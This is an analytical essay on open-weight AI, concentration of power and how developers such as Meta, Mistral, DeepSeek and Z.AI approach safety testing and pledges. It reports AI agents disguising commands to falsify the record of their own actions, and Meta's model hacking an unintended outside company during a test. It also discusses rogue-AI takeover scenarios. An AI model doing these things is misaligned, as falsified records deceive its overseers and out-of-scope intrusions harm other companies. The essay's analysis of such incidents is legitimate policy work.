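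The agents were trying to get a passing score, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they reasoned about how to hide from people. But they did not need to want power to break into a company. Some also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain commands that an agent had disguised as other commands, though as far as the investigators could tell, this happened only in small trials. A technique that deceives a scorer could also deceive a human supervisor, who reads the same records.

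### The break-in by Meta's model

Meta had its own incident shortly before Zuckerberg published his essay. On 5 August it disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked another company during a test of its hacking skills. Irregular, which was running the test, had mistakenly left the model connected to the internet, and the model exploited a flaw in the other company's systems. Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta, questioning its containment, its monitoring and how it decides to reduce a model's safeguards for testing.

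This case is much weaker evidence than OpenAI's. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, calls Meta's statement brief and vague. When ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reviewed reports that the model also altered the victim's systems, they were unconfirmed, and Meta had released no full account. The model was told to hack a target and hacked the wrong one, but without the transcript, outsiders can't tell whether it had evidence that the target was real. A break-in by a single model is also not evidence of whether agents would check or help one another.

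It does show that a company can lose control of a model whose weights it has never published. It also casts some doubt on the idea that several laboratories with different values are safer than one, because rivals that share contractors, tests and training methods can fail in the same way at nearly the same time. Willison notes on his blog that Irregular, which ran the test in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies, was also involved in similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

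### The power of the majority

Even if most agents served their users faithfully, they would still have to stop those that didn't. A fault that affected one agent in a million would leave a thousand misbehaving agents among a billion, nearly as many as used OpenAI's message board.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio disputes the claim that good AIs would beat bad ones because there are more good people. He says a well-meaning owner does not guarantee a well-behaved AI, because a system can acquire harmful subgoals while pursuing a harmless aim. He adds that a majority wins only where defence is at least about as easy as attack. A rogue system could choose the kind of attack that most favours the attacker, and he thinks the most likely choice is a biological weapon, which it could develop quietly and release all at once. Armies have mostly avoided such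 weapons because a pathogen may infect their own side, but that risk would not deter an AI.

That last step assumes a system that wants to destroy humanity, or at least does not mind doing so, and nobody has observed one. The point about attack and defence doesn't need that assumption. Zuckerberg's example of cybersecurity, where everyone can use the same tool to repair their own systems, is one of the most favourable he could have picked. In his example of superintelligent lawyers, a judge decides between the two sides. A biological attack has no judge and no quick repair, and a billion loyal agents could do little for people already infected.

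### Weights without computers

The hope that open release spreads power also needs some qualification, because running the weights takes hardware. A personal computer is enough for some small models. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) gives Meta's Muse Glimmer as an example. The best models need far more expensive hardware.

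People with the same model weights can still have unequal power, because those with more chips can run more copies. If one person can run a single copy and another can run 100,000, the second has the equivalent of a large workforce. Bengio argues that once a trained model can match the best human researchers, its owner can put hundreds of thousands of copies to work on AI research at once. Zuckerberg counts on the police having this advantage, but the companies and governments that own most of the chips will also get more out of any published model than the public will.

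Open weights also leave control of the next model with whoever can afford to train it. Bengio expects rising costs to keep that group very small, "giving them immense power". Fine-tuning an existing model costs much less, so published weights give a malicious group much of what it needs. They also help a small country, but it still depends on others for the next model.

Open release does give more people the ability to say no to a supplier or a foreign government. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that shared access to open AI also matters for protecting things like voting systems. He added that if everyone used models designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the models were fully open.

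### A system with 5% of the world's computing power

In Zuckerberg's example, a system makes itself 100 times as efficient. If it starts with 5 of every 100 units of the world's computing power and nobody else improves, its 5 units will do the work of 500, while everyone else still has 95. Its share of effective computing power will then be 500 / (500 + 95), or about 84%.

The system would stay below half only if its starting share *s* were small enough that 100*s* is less than 1 − *s*, which means *s* must be less than 1/101, or just under 1%. Zuckerberg's rule that most capacity should serve people's own goals therefore wouldn't keep the system below half, even if "most" means 95%.

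The result changes completely if the improvement spreads:

| Who becomes 100 times as efficient | Leading system's share | Combined share of those left behind |
|---|---|---|
| One system with 5% | 84% | 16% |
| Two systems with 5% each | 46% | 8% |
| Five systems with 5% each | 19% | 3% |
| Everyone | 5% | None left behind |

If everyone gains equally, the shares return to where they began and Zuckerberg's majority rule works. His "simplest" solution, simultaneous breakthroughs at several laboratories, is less attractive. If five laboratories make the breakthrough, no system dominates the others, but the five together hold 97% of effective computing power, leaving 3% for people who own three quarters of the world's chips. Power is then balanced among the laboratories, or among their AI systems if the laboratories have lost control, and individuals have very little unless the laboratories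 choose to pass on the gains.

So a great deal depends on how fast improvements spread. Zuckerberg writes that competitors copy innovations "within months", but whether that is fast enough depends on the pace of improvement. A system with 5% of computing power has less than half of the total, adjusted for efficiency, as long as it is less than 19 times as efficient as everyone else (95 / 5). It stays below half with a lead of four doublings in efficiency, but not five. In AISI's latest estimate, open models' hacking skills lag by up to seven months. If efficiency doubles once a year, a seven-month lead makes the leader about 1.5 times as efficient, and its share rises only from 5% to 7%. If efficiency doubles every month, the same lead makes it 128 times as efficient, and its share rises to 87%.

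Publishing weights would shorten the delay but not eliminate it. Others would get the more efficient model but not necessarily the method that produced it, which they would need to keep up with the next improvement. The leader would also have a strong reason not to give away its advantage.

The example is hypothetical. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that the industry had not achieved full self-improvement and that humans still chose the research goals. Nobody knows whether a hundredfold gain is possible. Effective computing power is also not the same as power over people. Even a brilliant weapon design needs a factory, and a government that acts in time can cut a data centre's electricity.

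Within those limits, the arithmetic helps compare the two dangers. Concentrated power is the more certain one, since a few companies and two countries already hold most of the chips. Loss of control is probably harder to reverse, because people have broken up monopolies and overthrown dictators but have no experience of taking power back from a machine. At the extreme, the two dangers become hard to separate. A system with 84% of effective computing power is a grave concentration of power if its owner controls it, and something worse if its owner doesn't. Zuckerberg suggests that an AI may safely direct its own goals as long as people keep the balance of power, but a fast enough improvement in AI would destroy that balance.

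### Aguirre's pause and Bengio's boards

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, wants governments to pause advanced AI development and favour tools that people can control. He pointed to the recent break-ins, including the one by Meta's model, and asked why Meta thinks that it or anyone else could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment".

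Zuckerberg's supporters could answer that a pause would itself concentrate great power, because somebody would have to enforce it. The enforcers would need the authority to inspect data centres everywhere and would decide who could resume work and when. Countries that complied would also have to trust that the others were not continuing in secret. Someone who fears tyranny more than accidents could reasonably prefer a messy competition. Supporters could also answer that companies can repair a faulty test environment, but OpenAI's experience in July makes that a weak reply.

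The reply shows that a pause has drawbacks, but not that competition is safe. Enforcing a pause may also be more practical than it sounds. Bengio concedes that AI is mostly software, which is easy to hide, but he points out that very few companies make the advanced chips that training requires, so governments could track the chips. This would work for new models but not for published ones, which people can run and fine-tune without the latest chips. Each release therefore reduces what a later pause could achieve.

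Bengio proposes sharing power over the laboratories instead of sharing the weights. Governments would require companies that build the most advanced systems to disclose what their models can do and to give board seats to independent scientists and representatives of civil society and other countries. Trusted outside researchers could examine the code under technical controls that stopped them from taking it away. This would address all three of the dangers he describes, but a bank in Paris or a ministry in Nairobi would still have no model it could keep running if the developer or the developer's government objected. The proposal also relies on elected governments to set the limits, but the most advanced laboratories are all in the United States and China, and China does not hold competitive national elections.

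## Do shared beliefs lead to similar safety practice?

Under Bengio's proposal, outsiders would help decide what a laboratory tests and releases. At present each developer mostly decides for itself, within legal limits. Companies that share a belief in open source take widely different precautions, even within one country, which suggests that the belief does not shape these decisions. One of the most demanding tests of an open-weight model came from OpenAI, which keeps its main models closed.

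### What developers have published and tested

The table below compares six developers that publish weights, with OpenAI's gpt-oss for contrast. Much of it comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which reviewed what companies had disclosed by 3 June 2026. The rest covers releases since then. "None reported" means the developer has not described such a test, though it may have run one.

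| Developer | Published safety framework | Tests reported before release | Outside testing | Pledges known to be signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Muse Spark: biological, cyber and loss of control | Muse Spark 1.1: Irregular, on hacking | Seoul |
| Mistral | None for severe risks | Large 3: none reported. Large 4: cyber | Large 4: security firms and public authorities | Seoul, EU code |
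| DeepSeek | None | V4: none reported | None reported | Chinese industry |
| Alibaba | None | Qwen 3.5 Max: none reported | None reported | Chinese industry (probably) |
| Moonshot | None known | Kimi K3.1 Pro: cyber | Kimi K3: British and American government institutes | None known |
| Z.AI | Only general advice for all developers | GLM-5: none reported. GLM-5.3: unspecified safety evaluations | GLM-5.3: security partners | Seoul, Chinese industry |
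| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | Yes | Biological and cyber, on versions retrained to be dangerous | Outside experts reviewed the method | Seoul, EU code, Paris Call |

Of the six, only Meta is known to have reported tests in all three areas, and it did so for Muse Spark, whose weights it kept closed. Its testers rated the model high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and moderate or lower with them. This supports Wang's later statement that biological risk was a reason to withhold the weights.

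The other developers have said much more about hacking than about biology or loss of control, but they do not always treat a hacking score as a test of safety. Z.AI reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds flaws in open-source software, but presented the score as a measure of skill. Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess cyber risk.

### Three voluntary pledges

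In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define red lines for dangerous capabilities and to plan what they would do if a model crossed one. The organisers also approached Chinese companies, but *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) records only one Chinese signatory, Zhipu (now Z.AI).

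That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a pledge of their own, which a think tank under China's industry ministry announced. Singer finds the two texts similar and in places identical. Signatories of both promised to test their own models for severe threats by attacking them, and to be open about what the models can and cannot do. The Chinese text adds security requirements for data and critical infrastructure, and a line about safety measures for open-source projects.

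It puts much less weight on red lines. Singer thinks the government may have found them too restrictive when it wanted AI to boost the economy. Sixteen of the 17 companies had not signed in Seoul, so the one that had must have been Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba credit for signing safety commitments, presumably these.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is less demanding than the EU code. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Meta, Google and the Chinese government did not sign. Google had accepted the EU code, so a missing signature is weak evidence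 of how seriously a company takes the danger.

Signed commitments are not much better evidence of safety practice. Two years after signing the Seoul commitments, OpenAI and Meta had safety frameworks, but Mistral and Z.AI had not published one for severe risks. DeepSeek promised to look for severe threats and be open about its models, but it reported no tests for dangerous capabilities in its V4 documentation. Moonshot is not known to have signed any commitment, yet it deliberately reduced its model's hacking ability and published the figures.

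The Chinese pledge may matter more as an early sign of future law. Singer points out that the industry alliance behind it made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### The AI Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Anthony Aguirre heads, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a 35-question survey. OpenAI, Meta and Z.AI answered the survey, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

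| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.AI | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Anthropic scored highest of the nine companies graded, but with only 2.66, a C+. Mistral came last, although Europe has some of the strictest AI laws. The index did not cover Moonshot, and it graded Meta and OpenAI on closed models, Muse Spark and GPT-5.5.

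The overall score is a poor measure of precautions against catastrophe because it also reflects privacy, whistleblowing and military work. It partly measures belief too. One indicator is whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk, and another is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. Mensch's dismissals of catastrophic risk therefore directly lower Mistral's score, so using the score as proof that dismissive leaders run careless companies would be circular.

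The risk assessment grade is more useful here because it covers tests that companies have carried out, not what they promise or believe. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI all received failing grades.

The institute admits that it struggles to tell a secretive company from a careless one because it relies on what companies disclose. This is a particular problem in China, where companies may satisfy regulators through filings and technical standards instead of publishing voluntary frameworks, so the institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese rules. But it found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses the risks of the most advanced models, so Chinese companies were probably not filing many unpublished tests of biological weapons risk with regulators.

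### Safeguards designed for open weights

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, surveyed what open-weight developers say about their safeguards. In October 2025 they picked the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose model that year. They took each one's most popular model and searched its documentation for five safeguards:

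- filtering dangerous material out of the training data
- training the model to resist tampering
- testing versions that someone has tampered with
- releasing the model in stages
- tracing copies and altered versions

Six of the ten developers mentioned filtering, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing tampered versions, and no developer mentioned the other three safeguards. Alibaba briefly mentioned filtering for Qwen3, while DeepSeek's report on R1 and Z.AI's on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards. The survey did not include Meta, Mistral or Moonshot. Casper and colleagues say their table is not a scorecard, since a developer may use a safeguard without documenting it.

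Of the ten developers, all five American ones mentioned filtering, but only one of the four Chinese developers did, and the one Korean developer did not. If nationality made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in 20 (10 of the 210 ways to choose six developers from ten). This suggests a difference between countries, but searching a small table for patterns is likely to turn one up.

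Nationality does not explain who tested tampered versions, since Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM reported no such tests either. A simpler explanation for the lack of tamper-resistant training is that it does not work well yet. Casper and colleagues find that outside testers can defeat the best methods with several hundred steps of further training. Even an attack that takes thousands of steps may last only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Even a developer very worried about catastrophe might reasonably skip a safeguard that fails so easily. The computation required is a weaker excuse for not filtering, since filtering in one study took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

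Safety practices have changed quickly since that survey. By the end of October 2026, Z.AI and Mistral had each released a flagship model in stages, and Moonshot had filtered its training data.

### Meta and Mistral

Zuckerberg and Mensch both distrust concentrated power and think that others in the industry exaggerate the danger, yet Mistral signed the EU code and Meta refused. The evidence up to June 2026 suggests that Meta was nonetheless the more careful company, so signing does not seem to indicate concern about catastrophe.

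Some of the difference comes from American law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta and several competitors expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta could therefore refuse a voluntary European code while preparing for similar requirements in the United States.

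But Meta published its first framework in February 2025, before any of those state laws had passed. The Seoul pledge may have prompted it, though Mistral had made the same pledge and published nothing comparable. Meta also has far more money and staff than Mistral, and its safety report on Muse Spark runs to at least 70 pages. Resources alone are not enough, since Alibaba is also very rich and reported no such tests.

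Mistral was more careful with Large 4 in October, letting outsiders test the model before publishing the weights. The AI Act's stricter duties or the model's skill at hacking could explain this. A change in Mensch's beliefs is a less likely explanation, because he was still playing down apocalyptic risks.

Mensch's beliefs do not even predict which dangers Mistral reports testing for. He considers mass manipulation the most serious near-term threat from AI, but Mistral's documentation for Large 3 mentions no test for it. Anthropic and Google both tested their flagship models for it, according to the Future of Life Institute.

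### Meta's open and closed models

Comparing Meta's own models removes some of these complications. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 and published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October. Its controlling shareholder and headquarters stayed the same, and its public philosophy nearly so, which means a general belief in openness cannot explain why it released only one model's weights. The decision might reflect the models' capabilities, as Meta's biological risk rating for Muse Spark suggests, or their commercial value.

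Meta's beliefs may also have changed more than Zuckerberg's essays suggest. Experts who graded the company for the index noticed a different attitude towards advanced AI risks after the leadership reshuffle that brought in Wang. New managers can change how a company tests its models while the founder keeps making the same case for openness. Most of the evidence about belief comes from what founders and chief executives say, so such a change could easily go unnoticed.

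### Four Chinese companies under one government

The Chinese government promotes open source, but that policy cannot by itself explain the different choices that four Chinese developers made in 2026. DeepSeek published V4 without reporting any tests for dangerous capabilities, Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, Moonshot limited its model's hacking ability, and Z.AI gave security partners early access.

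Capability best explains the choices of Z.AI and Moonshot, since each acted after one of its models had set a record for hacking among open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was less capable in the British tests, and DeepSeek took no comparable step. Alibaba's decision fits its cloud business.

Officials may still have put more pressure on some companies than on others. In July they reportedly discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, and Z.AI's staged release came the next month. The government presumably chose those companies partly because their models were advanced. If so, capability and official pressure could both have contributed to the staged release, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

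A draft technical standard from Shanghai may help explain why the Chinese precautions concentrate on hacking. According to the Future of Life Institute, the draft lists biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among a model's possible dangerous abilities, but its evaluation requirement covers only whether a model can help with cyberattacks. The draft is not binding, though Chinese companies often prepare for rules before they take effect.

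Moonshot's use of filtering is slightly odd on technical grounds. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, but consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Moonshot may have filtered dangerous biology too without announcing it, but if it did not, it left out the area where filtering has the better record.

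Z.AI has put the most in writing. Its staff and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework that Tse and colleagues published. It sorts models into three zones. Developers would publish the weights of green-zone models in full, restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone ones, and suspend the release of red-zone ones. They would also have to consider how well society could withstand harm from a model, so a model might become acceptable to release once hospitals and utilities had improved their defences.

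The framework says that testing maliciously retrained versions of a model should be a necessary step before any open release, and it cites OpenAI's work on gpt-oss as an example. Developers in different countries may therefore be converging on similar safety practices because they read the same technical research, whatever their leaders believe about openness. But the framework offers advice to developers in general and contains no promise by Z.AI to follow it.

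### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI took the risks of open weights seriously without being committed to open source. It already had a safety framework and staff who tested its closed models, so it could use both for gpt-oss. If the tests had stopped the release, OpenAI could still have sold ChatGPT and its other closed models. A company that depends on open weights to attract customers and recruits would lose more if its tests gave it reason not to publish.

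OpenAI and Meta also now have similar release policies, though they started with opposite approaches. Commercial position explains this better than belief in openness does, since Zuckerberg's case for openness has barely changed.

### Weighing the explanations

Model capability best explains when developers take new precautions. Z.AI, Moonshot and Mistral all added safeguards in the second half of 2026, soon after open-weight models became much better at hacking, and most of those safeguards address hacking. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also build very strong models and report much less about their dangers, so capability does not explain everything.

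Commercial position is a better guide to which models a company publishes. It accounts for Alibaba's closed flagship and for Meta's change of policy after Meta began selling access. Law mostly affects what companies write down and sign, but it could start to affect releases if European regulators enforce the AI Act strictly or Chinese officials start refusing export registrations. The Chinese government already decides what its companies may publish, but the four companies show that this still leaves them a lot of choice.

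Belief in openness probably matters most when a company such as DeepSeek first decides whether to publish a model's weights. The company can't work out from that belief what to test, or what to do if a test goes badly. Two developers who both want to spread AI widely can disagree about whether it is worth testing a model for biological weapons risks.

### What developers say about their motives

In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) asked developers directly about their motives. They began with the 250 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face that met their criteria, then chose a varied group of projects and interviewed 17 people from 14 of them. The group included projects from companies such as Meta and China's Ant Group, research institutes in Beijing and Singapore, volunteer communities and Norway's national library. Of the six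 developers in the comparison above, only Meta took part.

Many of the motives were the same across countries. Developers in Thailand and Germany said they could not match the largest companies alone and hoped shared models would help their regions catch up. AI Singapore wanted to stop any single company or country from keeping the benefits of AI to itself. Some developers wanted models that worked well in Polish, Thai or African languages, and others felt that taxpayers should receive what they had paid for.

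The companies' representatives talked more about business. Meta's interviewee described promoting Llama on other firms' devices, from phones to medical equipment. The developer from Ant Group said companies hoped to become famous by contributing to open projects. He also guessed that half of China's open-source AI community were passionate doctoral students who did little but sleep and work.

The researchers do not report anyone saying that they published models to prevent a catastrophe or to let many AI systems keep one another in check. This is only weak evidence that developers don't think about such things, because the researchers did not ask about catastrophic risk. They asked how projects collaborate, what motivates people to join and who makes the decisions.

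People with similar hopes for openness can still disagree about it, as they did at a workshop that Smith and colleagues organised. Participants from several sectors worked out shared visions of a desirable future, but when they tried to turn these into actions, they differed over whether openness was a goal in itself or a means to something else, and whether it should be mandatory or conditional. They were not a representative sample of model developers.

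Surveys about existential risk have sampled a different group. The one Bengio cites covered researchers who had published machine learning papers, whether or not they had ever helped release a model. It can show that many people in the field are worried, but not whether those who publish weights worry less than their colleagues. None of these studies compares how open-weight developers in different countries think about catastrophe.

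A useful survey would ask engineers and safety staff at companies such as Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek the same questions and let them answer anonymously. It would ask how likely they think each kind of catastrophe is and what test result would lead them to withhold a model. Their answers might differ a good deal from what their chief executives say in interviews.

### Seven developers and five explanations

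Seven developers are too few to separate the effects of belief, law, commercial position, capability and state direction on safety practice. Even if each factor were either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and seven developers can cover at most seven of them. Mistral is the only French company in the comparison, so an effect of European law would look the same as a peculiarity of the company.

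The developers also influence one another. Moonshot compares its models with the best closed ones, and Z.AI's staff have studied OpenAI's tests. When two companies adopt the same safeguard, one may have copied the other.

All seven developers publish weights, so comparing them cannot show how much belief in openness affects the decision to publish. Measuring that effect would require a comparison with similar companies that decided not to publish them, such as Anthropic, but those companies also differ in other ways.

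A small group of developers is still worth studying because their models are so widely used. Linåker and colleagues cite research which found that 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads. The precautions of a few large developers therefore affect far more people than those of a typical developer.

A decision that went against a developer's other incentives would be the best evidence that belief affects safety practice. For example, Mistral might withhold a profitable model that European law allowed it to publish, or a Chinese developer might filter dangerous biology from its training data before any regulator or customer asked it to.
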